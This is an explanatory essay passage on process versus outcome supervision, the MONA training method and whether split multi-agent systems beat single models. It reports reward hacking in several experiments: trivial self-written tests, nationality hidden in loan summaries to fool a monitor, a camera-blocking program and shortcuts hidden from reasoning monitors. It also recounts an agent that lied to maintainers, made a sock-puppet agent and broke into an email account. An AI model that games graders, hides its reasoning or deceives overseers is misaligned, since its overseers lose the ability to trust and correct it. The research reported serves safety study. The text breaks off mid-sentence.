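Researchers have compared the two methods mostly on mathematics, where both the steps and the answers are easy to check. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used school-level problems much like the one about trams. Training on final answers produced about as many correct answers as training on steps, and needed less labelling. But to get few solutions like B, with a right answer and wrong steps, the researchers needed feedback on steps or a reward model that imitated such feedback. They reduced the share of correct-answer solutions with faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from 14.0% in the best earlier system.

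Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a larger advantage for training on steps in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). People labelled about 800,000 individual steps in solutions to competition problems, and a reward model learned to predict the labels. The researchers then had a language model attempt each of 500 test problems up to 1,860 times, and had a reward model pick one attempt for each problem. The reward model trained on steps picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for one trained on final answers. The two had learned from different data, but a smaller controlled comparison also favoured training on steps.

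*Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, OpenAI's announcement of this result, says that process supervision also benefits alignment by directly training a model to produce reasoning that people endorse. The experiment didn't test this, because Lightman and colleagues used the reward model to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. A model can also write reasoning that people would endorse without using it to reach its answer, as the work on faithfulness showed.

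In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a result that many people took as settling the question in favour of training on outcomes. *DeepSeek-R1* describes R1-Zero, which started as an ordinary language model and learned to reason from rewards given only for correct final answers and for following a required format. Nobody showed it how to divide up a problem. Its score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and it learned by itself to write longer solutions and recheck its work. However, its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. For the finished R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance.

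DeepSeek had also tried rewarding steps, and reported three problems. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Their correctness is hard to judge, since automatic labels were unsatisfactory and human ones don't scale. And once a neural network grades the steps, the model being trained learns to exploit the network's mistakes. DeepSeek avoided neural graders for final answers in reasoning tasks for the same reason, and used simple rules such as comparing an answer with the key. So its experience supports exact checks over approximate ones at least as much as it supports rewarding outcomes over steps. The transit system has no exact check, whether or not the problem is decomposed.

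Theory also gives some support to outcome supervision. Theorists have proved that, under standard assumptions about how well the training data covers good solutions, learning from final results requires more data than learning from each step by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps. That rules out exponential growth, but the factor could still be large. For a task with 100 steps, a quadratic factor would be 10,000.

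The assumption about coverage also matters. If a model gets each of five steps right one time in ten, it gets all five right only about once in 100,000 attempts, and until it does, outcome supervision gives it nothing to learn from. Decomposition can produce the first successes, as it did for the network that Shin and colleagues trained on string operations, and training can then switch to outcome supervision.

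### MONA

These experiments tested which method gives better answers. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, examined which one keeps a model from learning to cheat. Its senior author, Rohin Shah, had defended the prospects of HCH against Wentworth.

MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". At step *i* of a task with *T* steps, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected total of

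*r*<sub>i</sub> + *r*<sub>i+1</sub> + … + *r*<sub>T</sub>,

which is the reward for this step plus all the rewards that follow. MONA favours the action with the highest value of

*r*<sub>i</sub> + *a*<sub>i</sub>,

where *a*<sub>i</sub> is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later on. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing how things turn out. The model can still learn to carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps look promising to the overseer.

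MONA therefore differs from the process supervision in the mathematics experiments. A developer can reward every step and still let later rewards influence earlier steps, as ordinary reinforcement learning does. Training then reinforces early steps that make a later reward easier to cheat, even if those steps earn nothing extra themselves. MONA removes the influence of later rewards on earlier steps. It divides only the training signal and leaves the task whole, so the model can still see everything it has done so far.

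In the first experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program. The tests earned a reward for being valid and correct, but not for being thorough, and the program earned one for passing them. Suppose that easy and thorough tests each earn 1 point, and that the program then earns 1 point on the easy tests and 0.5 on the thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two rewards, so it favours easy tests, which total 2 points rather than 1.5. MONA counts only the tests' own reward when training the model to write them. That reward is 1 point either way, so the model has no incentive to start writing easy tests.

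With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. It scored higher than the MONA model on its own tests but lower on a separate set of good ones.

The second experiment was about hidden reasoning. The model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. A second model monitored the rewrite and penalised any direct or indirect reference to nationality. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

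The ordinarily trained model scored almost perfectly, although the monitor found hardly anything to penalise. The model had learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. One applicant, a Welsh teacher, earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, which the model summarised as "a very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the model wrote that the applicant had "very little disposable income". The MONA model scored about 70%, the best possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

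The researchers also accidentally ran a version of this experiment in which the monitor rewarded references to nationality instead of penalising them. The model still encoded nationality in its tone and never mentioned it openly, probably because it was already unlikely to mention it. So in this case the reward for good loan decisions produced the hidden code, and the monitor's penalty contributed little.

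The third experiment used a simple grid on which a program pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects the first box going in, so the program can earn a second point by blocking the camera with one of the boxes. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the training looked. The further it looked, the more likely the program was to block the camera. Looking only one step ahead prevented this, but the program then needed better forecasts from the overseer to complete the task. Even when the forecasts were poor, the researchers could find an intermediate number of steps at which the program performed well without blocking the camera.

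The benefit disappears if the forecast depends on actual results. Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used its score as the forecast. The model quickly learned to pass nationality to the frozen copy in code. They expect a prediction market to fail in the same way, because traders would notice the code, predict good loan decisions, and bid the forecast up without telling anyone why.

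### What MONA costs

MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. In some runs of the programming experiment, the model wrote a program that just listed the expected answer to each test. The researchers had penalised long programs to discourage this. They think single-step cheating is usually easier to notice and less damaging than cheating spread over several steps, provided developers keep each step small enough. Nobody knows how small the steps must be for a very capable system.

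A model trained with MONA will also usually earn less of the measured reward, because it isn't trained to maximise the total. It would probably never learn a Move 37. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss for systems far more capable than people, but advise developers not to use MONA on current ones. They gave this advice in January 2025, when one of them wrote in the discussion of *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback* (Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, 2025) that there was little serious cheating of any kind in current systems.

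The experiments don't show how large the loss would be on ordinary work. The researchers chose all three tasks because each had a flaw the model could exploit. When a reader asked for results on tasks chosen differently, one of the researchers agreed that these would be valuable but said the core team had moved on. The language model tasks also had only two steps each, so an overseer never had to judge a step deep inside a long project.

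That situation most worries the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023). He was responding to a version of process supervision that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, had explained to him. One of MONA's authors later confirmed that it was the same idea as MONA. In Karnofsky's version, the AI thinks for up to several hours without access to the outside world, then proposes a step such as sending an email. Now and then, people stop and judge the proposal before anyone carries it out, and training adjusts only the thinking that led to it.

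Byrnes points out that an AI trained on each step would be a strange worker. Even a lazy or disloyal employee cares a little about what happens after sending an email, if only because they will have to discuss it at a meeting next week, whereas the AI would learn only to make the email look good to an auditor.

Suppose the AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking the bolt supplier at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. This might be an excellent idea, but an auditor couldn't tell without knowing the design in detail. The auditor also has to reject almost all the proposals that sound plausible but are useless. If only one of a thousand plausible proposals is useful and the auditor wrongly approves 1% of the others, about ten useless proposals will pass along with the useful one. An AI that optimises only for approval then has about a one in eleven chance of choosing the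 useful one. Auditors could do better by learning as much about the project as the AI has, but that could mean repeating most of its work.

Proposals to gather information are even harder to judge. An AI might ask to buy a $225 standard on laser safety because it is unsure of the rules. The auditor can't see whether the AI is unsure, and training gives the AI no reason to be honest about that. At best, it learns to ask for information that the auditor thinks it might need. For reasons like these, Byrnes thinks the loss of capability is "potentially infinite" once AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, meaning that a system trained this way might accomplish nothing significant.

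A similar worry came up in the discussion of MONA, where a reader expected a computer-using agent to learn actions that impress its judges but achieve nothing. A co-author replied with the example of booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on the menu, but can see the mistake at the next step and will approve going back. The co-author expected such an agent to be somewhat inefficient but still useful. That seems right for restaurant bookings, where the overseer understands the whole task, but it doesn't address the aeroplane example.

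Byrnes accepts that Karnofsky's version solves one safety problem. If an AI gains a little money or influence by improper means and this improves its results, outcome supervision will reinforce the behaviour, whereas auditing proposals before anyone acts on them will not. But hours of private thinking still train an AI to plan, to pursue goals of its own, and to work out how its auditors think. Such an AI could come to care about something beyond the next audit, and behave well until it had a chance to act on it. Farquhar and colleagues list much the same possibility among MONA's limitations, saying that training doesn't encourage it but can't rule it out.

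Developers could shorten the AI's thinking until it leaves no room for a dangerous plan. Byrnes would then no longer worry about the AI's plans, but he would doubt that it could do much useful work. The earlier dispute over short pieces of work raised a similar dilemma about the people in the tree. Byrnes is describing a future AI that learns somewhat like a human brain, and he says that people who expect something closer to today's language models may reasonably disagree.

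### Gaming the grader and hiding the steps

Training on results has become riskier as models have become better at finding ways to cheat. Christiano, whose work on learning from human ratings underlies much of modern training, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would be pursuing goals and nobody could stop them. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports the reasoning behind the warning, which is that training on human ratings gives a model an incentive to score highly rather than teaching it to help people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

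Christiano's example came from a test of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete its task, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When the project's maintainers blocked it, the agent lied to them, created a second agent that posed as a user and supported the request, and broke into a maintainer's email account.

A careful overseer who approved each step in advance would have stopped this almost at once. Still, the story is only indirect evidence about training, because it doesn't show what rewards led to the behaviour. Christiano's warning also applies to supervising each step, because a model can learn to please people whether they rate its steps or its results. In an interview the same month, summarised in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expected better graders and fixes for known cheats to help for the next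 few generations of models. He thought no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a 2026 training run in which Google accidentally penalised a model whenever its written reasoning mentioned a shortcut. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement and missed the growing share of hidden shortcuts. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

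The episode is a warning for process supervision, which rewards and penalises individual steps. But it is probably better evidence about combining process supervision with outcome rewards than about process supervision alone. If the run also rewarded results, as most reinforcement learning does, the model could still earn reward by taking shortcuts and was penalised only for mentioning them. A model that gains nothing from the results of a shortcut has less reason to hide one. However, Stuhlmüller and Byun expected most real systems to fall between the two methods, and DeepSeek's success with outcome rewards gives developers little reason to abandon them.

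Karnofsky's version partly avoids this problem because its auditors score only the proposed step, not the thinking that led to it. Developers could then read that thinking for signs of cheating without directly training the model to hide them. Ought's version would train on the reasoning itself, so it would lack this independent check.

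## With equal computing, does one model beat several working on pieces?

Few developers will use a divided system, however safe, if an undivided model does the same work better with the same amount of computing. Researchers have compared the two using ordinary language models. In a single-agent system, one model works through the whole task in one continuous context. The context is all the text the model processes, including its instructions, any documents and its own earlier reasoning. In a multi-agent system, several model calls receive different parts of the context and exchange messages.

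### Why the computing has to match

If each of five agents gets as much computing as a single model, the team uses five times as much in total and may win for that reason alone. Researchers usually measure computing in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) limited how many tokens each system could use for reasoning. Their averages over four models and two sets of questions show how an unequal comparison can mislead. Copies of a model debating each other answered 40.3% of questions correctly with 2,000 tokens in total, while a single model answered 39.0% correctly with 500 tokens and 42.1% with 2,000.

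Larger teams also tend to use more tokens in total. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when agents built web applications, each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, but total token use kept rising with team size.

Iterated amplification doesn't require a team of model copies to beat a single copy given the same computing, because distillation trains a single model to reproduce the team's improvement. But a developer could instead spend that computing on letting one copy think for longer, then train on its answers, much as Deep Cogito does. Comparing the two methods with equal computing shows whether splitting the task adds anything that longer thinking doesn't.

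### Messages cannot add information

Tran and Kiela argue that one model should have the advantage in principle. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* the full context available to a single model, and *M* the messages that agents in a team pass to one another. The agents write *M* using what is in *C*. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, then says that

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

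where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another.

Suppose a file shows which of four equally likely tram stops needs rebuilding. A colleague reads it and reports only that the stop is north of the river, where two of the four are. The person who gets the message has to guess between those two. The file contains two bits of information about the answer and the message contains one. A better message could have contained both bits, but no message could contain more than the file.

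The same conclusion follows without measuring information. One model with the full context could write itself the same messages a team would send, ignore everything else, and be right just as often. So the best possible single system makes no more mistakes than the best possible team.

This argument assumes that the single model uses its context perfectly, so that a fact on page 300 is as useful to it as a fact in the last sentence. It also assumes that the messages contain nothing from outside *C*. If each agent looks up something that the single model never receives, the team can have more information.

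In problem factorisation, some of the loss is deliberate, because messages short enough for people to check have to leave things out.

### Tests on chains of facts

Tran and Kiela tested the argument on FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that each require several facts. They kept only the MuSiQue questions that need a chain of four facts. They used Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

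They compared one model with five kinds of team. In two of these, a planner split the question, either into ordered steps or into subtasks that agents solved in parallel. The other three didn't split it. In one, agents took different roles, such as solver and sceptic. In another, two agents answered and then criticised each other. In the last, several agents answered independently and a judge chose an answer. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

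| Reasoning tokens allowed | One model | Ordered steps | Parallel subtasks | Roles | Debate | Independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

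One model had the best average at every token budget except the smallest. Tran and Kiela discount that exception because 100 tokens are too few for any of the systems to reason usefully. With 10,000 tokens, the teams that didn't split the question nearly matched the single model, while the two that did were about three and four points behind. The agents in those two teams could read the original question alongside their own part, so they were less isolated than the participants in Ought's experiments.

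Some individual results differ from the averages. With 5,000 tokens, a debate between copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 47.0% of the MuSiQue questions correctly, against 41.9% for one copy. But when Tran and Kiela told the single copy to consider several interpretations before answering, it reached 45.5%. They count differences this small as ties.

The budgets were also upper limits, and the teams usually used more tokens than the single model. On FRAMES, with a 10,000-token limit, one copy of Qwen3-30B used 1,307 on average and the team of independent agents used 5,571. Both answered 26.3% of the questions. Using fewer tokens makes the single model's results more impressive, although the figures for Gemini are less certain because Google treats its budget as a guide and the reported token counts don't match the visible reasoning.

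Tran and Kiela also found that on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash alone correctly answered 124 questions that the team working in ordered steps got wrong, and the reverse happened on 72. The team's reasoning covered about twice as many people, places and other candidates, which sometimes led to an answer the single model had missed. But it also drifted from the question. In 23 of those 124 questions, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but was dropped before the end.

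To test the assumption of perfect context use, Tran and Kiela damaged Qwen3-30B's reasoning before it gave an answer. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single model still beat the team working in ordered steps. When they replaced 70%, the team was clearly ahead. Masking tokens had a similar effect, but the single model stayed ahead when Tran and Kiela added irrelevant sentences, and regained a small lead when they deleted most of the text. So a team can do better when a model struggles to use its context, but this experiment can't show when that happens in ordinary work, because the researchers chose the amount of damage.

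### A theorem in favour of teams

Bohan Tang and colleagues proved in 2025 that a team's relative advantage over one agent grows with a task's depth, meaning the number of steps, and that nothing limits this growth. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, explain how the proof works. At each step, *N* agents answer independently. If at least one is right, a selector picks the right answer with probability *r*. If each agent is right with probability *σ*, the team completes a task of *d* steps with probability

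[*r*(1 − (1 − *σ*)<sup>*N*</sup>)]<sup>*d*</sup>,

while one agent succeeds with probability *σ*<sup>*d*</sup>.

Suppose a team has three agents, each right 90% of the time, and a selector that succeeds 99% of the time. The team then gets 98.9% of steps right. Over ten steps, the team succeeds 90% of the time and a single agent 35%. Over fifty steps, the figures are 58% and 0.5%, so the team's advantage grows from a factor of 2.6 to more than 100.

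But the team makes three attempts at every step and the single agent makes one, so the computing is not equal. The proof also treats the agents' mistakes as independent, although copies of one model often make the same mistakes. And no agent in the proof hands work to another or benefits from a shorter context. Anchan and Sen conclude that the theorem is about repeated attempts and provides little evidence about decomposition, though people often cite it for that.

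With the same total computing, several short attempts can still beat one long one. In one of Anchan and Sen's illustrations, a single short attempt fails 16% of the time, and longer thinking lowers this to 8% at best. With enough short attempts, a vote among them fails less than 8% of the time if fewer than about half of an attempt's failures are shared by all the attempts.

### When a handoff pays for itself

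Tran and Kiela's argument and Tang's theorem both leave out how a model's accuracy changes as its context fills up, which is central to Anchan and Sen's model. Splitting a task gives each agent a fresh, short context, but every handoff can lose something. They call their measure of this loss the handoff tax. Splitting is worth it when fresh contexts prevent more mistakes than handoffs cause.

Their example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction at a time. The instructions take up 1,000 tokens and each transaction adds 400. Anchan and Sen assume that a step with *c* tokens in its context succeeds with probability *e*<sup>−*g*</sup>, where

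*g* = 0.002 + 0.000005*c*.

For a single agent, this works out as *g* = 0.007 + 0.002*t* at transaction *t*. The agent fails about 1% of the time on the first transaction, 5% on the 22nd and 19% on the hundredth. The ledger comes out right only if every step does, so the values of *g* add up. For *L* transactions, the total is

0.007*L* + 0.001*L*(*L* + 1).

The second term grows with the square of the ledger's length, which is why one agent does so badly on long ledgers.

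Now suppose each agent handles five transactions and then writes a 300-token summary for a new one. The first agent's total is 0.065. Each later agent has a total of 0.0725, because it must also read the summary, plus 0.02 for the handoff, which lowers the chance of success by about 2%. A ledger of 100 transactions needs twenty agents, so its total is

0.065 + 19 × 0.0925 ≈ 1.82,

and *e*<sup>−1.82</sup> is about 16%. For one agent the total is 10.8, which leaves it one chance in about 49,000.

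The next table applies the same equations to ledgers of three lengths. The results are only illustrative, because Anchan and Sen chose plausible inputs rather than measuring them.

| Transactions | One agent | A new agent every five transactions | A new agent every transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 91.9% | 90.9% | 85.1% |
| 20 | 57.1% | 71.0% | 55.5% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16.2% | 4.8% |

With six transactions, the five-step agents pay for a handoff and get almost nothing in return. They first pull ahead at eight. Agents that handle only one transaction each don't overtake the single agent until 22, because they pay for a handoff every time. On a long ledger, the best number of transactions per agent is about

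√(2 × 0.02 / 0.002) ≈ 4.5,

where 0.02 is the cost of a handoff and 0.002 is how much *g* rises with each transaction. More expensive handoffs call for larger pieces. This is a problem for proposals that want very small pieces so that people can check them, unless the units can pass on everything that matters. The agents that completed a million-step puzzle did this by handing over the complete state of the puzzle at every move.

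If *g* didn't rise with context length, every handoff would bring a loss and no gain, and one agent would win on ledgers of any length. Tran and Kiela reach that conclusion under much the same assumption. If *g* keeps rising, splitting always wins on a long enough ledger. If it rises and then levels off, the result depends on whether the total gain from a fresh context ever exceeds the loss from one handoff.

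In this calculation, a single agent would do equally well if it summarised its work every five transactions, discarded the rest of its context and carried on. The reliability comes from clearing the context, so it is not by itself a reason to give different agents different subtasks.

### A measured ledger

Anchan and Sen then had a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, reconcile real ledgers. Each ledger started with a balance of 50,000 and included deposits, withdrawals, percentage fees and temporary holds. Some transactions released a hold or reversed a payment from three to twelve steps earlier and identified it only by number, so an agent had to find the amount in its context or in a handoff note.

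In the first measurement, the single agent failed on 2.7% of steps when its context was under 2,000 tokens and on 71% when the context was over 36,000.

To measure handoff loss, Anchan and Sen ran twelve transactions and then had the model do the next five twice, once continuing the same conversation and once starting from a note. Leaving out fees, the model failed on 5.2% of steps when it continued and 2.0% when it started from a medium-length note. Starting from a note was better overall because the context was shorter. After allowing for the shorter context, they estimated a handoff loss of 0.036 on the same scale as *g*. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.18, so the true loss could be zero or several times higher.

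From these measurements they calculated that five-step agents should overtake a single agent at about 10 transactions. They compared the two systems on 100 ledgers at each of three lengths. In the table, a ledger counts as a success if every step except the fees was right and every handoff note carried the balance forward correctly. (A fee depends on the balance, so one early mistake makes all later fees wrong.)

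| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Split, predicted | Split, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The split system was also ahead when only the final balance counted, by 64% to 49%, 18% to 4%, and 10% to 0%.

This supports the model, but it is a single test with one AI model and one kind of task. All three ledger lengths were above the predicted crossover, so the experiment didn't test whether a single agent wins on shorter ledgers. The crossover could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 27. Anchan and Sen also chose how to calculate the predictions only after all the runs had finished, so the close match is less impressive than if they had made the predictions in advance.

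The computing was only roughly equal. Each step had the same limit in both systems, but the handoff notes came on top of that limit. With 20 transactions, the split system wrote about twice as many tokens as the single agent, and with 100 they wrote about the same number. However, the single agent reread its growing context at every step. On the longest ledgers it read two million tokens, ten times as many as the split system. Which system used more computing depends on whether reading is counted as well as writing.

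An earlier trial with the same AI model shows how much the choice of task matters. Anchan and Sen put up to about 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text in front of arithmetic problems. The share of wrong answers stayed between 3.5% and 6%. But with the longest text, the model omitted the required answer line in 25.5% of cases, though its number was usually still right. Splitting the input would not improve the arithmetic. It might help with the missing line, but so might repeating the instruction next to the question.

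### Which tasks gain from a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team on six very different sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It gave each system the same maximum number of rounds in total, so each agent in a team had fewer than an agent working alone.

Teams did best on financial research at the level of a junior analyst. One agent succeeded 34.9% of the time and a team with a coordinator 63.1%, a relative gain of 81%. A single agent tended to run one search after another and cover too little of the question, while a team could investigate different parts at once.

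Teams did worst at crafting objects in the video game Minecraft. One agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, while the four teams succeeded between 17.0% and 34.6% of the time, a relative loss of 39% to 70%. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. One team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although looking up the recipe was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used up its budget on messages about the task.

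The other results were less extreme. Compared with one agent, teams ranged from 35% worse to 9% better on web research, and from 11% worse to 6% better on office tasks. On software engineering, all four teams were slightly worse, though each result is based on only 20 problems.

Adding agents generally hurt performance when a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. This is a tendency rather than a strict limit, although Kim and colleagues call it a capability ceiling. One agent completed 62.9% of the office tasks, and the best team still improved on that slightly. Their full statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in performance. It is better at choosing between designs, and picked the best one for 87% of the configurations they held back for testing.

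These results fit Anchan and Sen's account fairly well. A three-step crafting job has no long context for a team to divide up, so coordination adds work with almost no benefit. Financial research involves a lot of reading, and agents can do much of it separately. The transit comparison resembles financial research while people are collecting facts about each design, but is more like crafting when one decision limits the next, as when the route determines which tunnel is possible.

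### Who designs the split

A model may be unable to find a good way to split a task, even if one exists. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, tested six systems that automatically choose agents and divide the work among them. They compared these systems with a simpler method, which was to ask one model each question five times and take the most common answer. The simpler method usually did at least as well, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The automatic systems were clearly better only on very hard mathematics with the two strongest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

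The tasks might have been unsuitable for splitting, so the researchers built a more suitable one. Each problem contained 30 days of share prices for several companies and a list of investors' trades. The system had to work out when each investor could have reached a certain profit, and then who could have done so first or last. The calculation for one investor doesn't depend on the others.

The researchers also designed a team for this task themselves. A model first turned the problem into a structured plan. For each investor, one agent then found the relevant prices and another did the calculation, without seeing the rest of the tables. An ordinary program ran the agents and made the final comparison.

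The expert design raised GPT-5's accuracy from 57.0% to 96.5%. The automatic systems added at most six points, at nearly twice the cost, while the expert design cost only about 16% more than the five repeated answers. Weaker models gained much less. GPT-OSS-120B improved from 26.1% to 36.1%. Splitting a task can't help much if the model fails at the subtasks, and GPT-4o hardly improved because it still made too many mistakes in finding prices and calculating.

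The result for GPT-5 is the clearest evidence here that one model can do far better on pieces than on a whole task with a similar amount of computing. But the gain didn't come only from splitting the task, because ordinary code also took over the coordination and the final comparison. The designers also knew how to divide the problems because they had built them, an advantage that someone comparing transit systems wouldn't have.

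Jwalapuram and colleagues found that many of the automatic systems barely divided the work. In one, the agents all agreed immediately in more than 90% of cases with GPT-5. Another searched for the best design and often chose a design that ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers. In a third, a model that was supposed to choose the best result favoured whichever ones came first. These failures are partly evidence of poor search methods, so they don't show that good ways to split the work are rare.

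People and models tend to make different mistakes when they split tasks. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) note in *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* that a plan fixed by a human designer can include checks for known weaknesses but can't adapt to an unusual case. A model can adapt its plan to the question, but may skip a necessary subtask or add irrelevant ones. GPT-5-mini did both when it split a suspicious conversation into questions about gardening. A common compromise is for people to provide an outline and a model to fill in the details. This may also suit oversight, since people would at least choose the main questions.

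### The answer can change with the model

Results differ between models even when the task and the way of splitting it are the same. In *WybeCoder*, Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) had models write programs and prove them correct in Lean, the proof checker DeepSeek's researchers also used. A sequential agent wrote a program and a proof, read Lean's error messages and tried again. The split system extracted each statement that had to be true for the program to be correct and gave it to a separate agent. An agent that thought its statement was impossible to prove could ask for a change to the program, and proofs of statements the change didn't affect could carry over.

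The table shows the percentage of problems each system solved on two sets of tests, called Verina and Clever-Loom.

| Model | Verina, sequential | Verina, split | Clever-Loom, sequential | Clever-Loom, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.6 | 57.7 | 53.8 | 46.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6 | 57.7 | 32.8 | 34.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.3 | 51.9 | 59.6 | 41.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.1 | 66.7 | 62.1 | 57.8 |

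Splitting problems helped Gemini 3 Pro a little and hurt the other three models. The split system was allowed up to 1,024 turns per problem, against 512 for the other system, so the limits on computing can't explain those losses. When Gloeckle and colleagues compared the two systems on Verina at different levels of computing, which one did better still depended on the model.

These results are surprising because the task seems ideal for splitting. The statements are exact, each agent can work alone, and Lean catches every invalid proof. One possible reason is that a sequential agent can change its program as soon as a proof becomes awkward, while an agent given a single statement sees only part of the difficulty.

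The split system could, however, make use of much more computing, which matters for amplification. With GPT-5 on Clever-Loom, a single run of the split system was worth continuing for about 1,200 model calls before starting a new one, compared with 22 calls for the sequential agent. Using Claude Opus 4.5, the split system also proved an implementation of Heapsort, a fairly complicated sorting algorithm, with 357 agents. But people had first divided the algorithm into three parts and written down what each part had to do. With the same kind of help on Quicksort and Mergesort, the system failed to prove one of the three parts each time.

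### What better models change

Better models should make long contexts less of a problem. In Anchan and Sen's ledger, if growing context reduced accuracy only half as fast, agents that handle one transaction each would overtake a single agent at 42 transactions instead of 22. Better models may also write better handoff notes, which would lower that threshold. Researchers would have to measure which effect is larger for each model.

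The limited evidence on successive models doesn't suggest that teams are catching up. Tran and Kiela tested several versions of Gemini on the MuSiQue questions with no limit on reasoning, both as a single model and as a team working in ordered steps. Both improved with newer versions, and the single model usually stayed slightly ahead. Kim and colleagues found that their designs also ranked consistently on newer models that they had not used to develop their predictions.

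But nearly all of these comparisons used models from 2025 or earlier, and models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The tested tasks were small: MuSiQue questions need only four facts, and the longest ledger had only 100 transactions. Longer projects fill more of a single context, which favours splitting, but they also contain more decisions that depend on one another, which makes each handoff a bigger disadvantage.

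## What have large teams of AI agents shown?

In 2025 a team of AI agents completed a puzzle of more than a million moves without a mistake. In September 2026 another team, with about 10,000 agents, solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Neither team was built to test problem factorisation as an alignment strategy. That strategy calls for weak units that each see only a piece of the task, and for steps small enough for a person to check. It also has to work when nobody can check the final answer independently.

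### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2<sup>*D*</sup> − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Language models previously given the whole puzzle could usually solve it with five or six disks, but almost always failed with more.

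Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate model call. The agent saw the rules, the previous move, the current position of every disk, and a two-part strategy that works for any even number of disks:

1. If the previous move did not move the smallest disk, move it one peg clockwise.
2. Otherwise, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

Each agent replied with its move and the new position, which went to the next agent. No agent needed the history of the game, so the millionth had as little to read as the first. In tests with different numbers of disks, the error rate per move stayed roughly constant as the puzzle got longer.

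The model was GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. In a trial it got about 0.22% of moves wrong, which would mean about 2,300 mistakes over the whole puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues therefore had several copies answer each question until one answer led every other by *k* votes. With *k* = 3, the first three answers settle a move if they all match. If one of them differs, at least two more copies have to answer.

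Let *p* be the chance that a single vote is right, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong votes are for the same move. Every sequence of votes that ends with the wrong move *k* ahead has a mirror image that ends with the right move *k* ahead. The two sequences differ in probability only because of those *k* extra votes, so the odds of a wrong result are ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup> to 1. The chance of getting all *s* moves right is then

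P(all right) = [1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>]<sup>−*s*</sup>.

With GPT-4.1-mini's error rate, the formula gives these results for the 20-disk puzzle:

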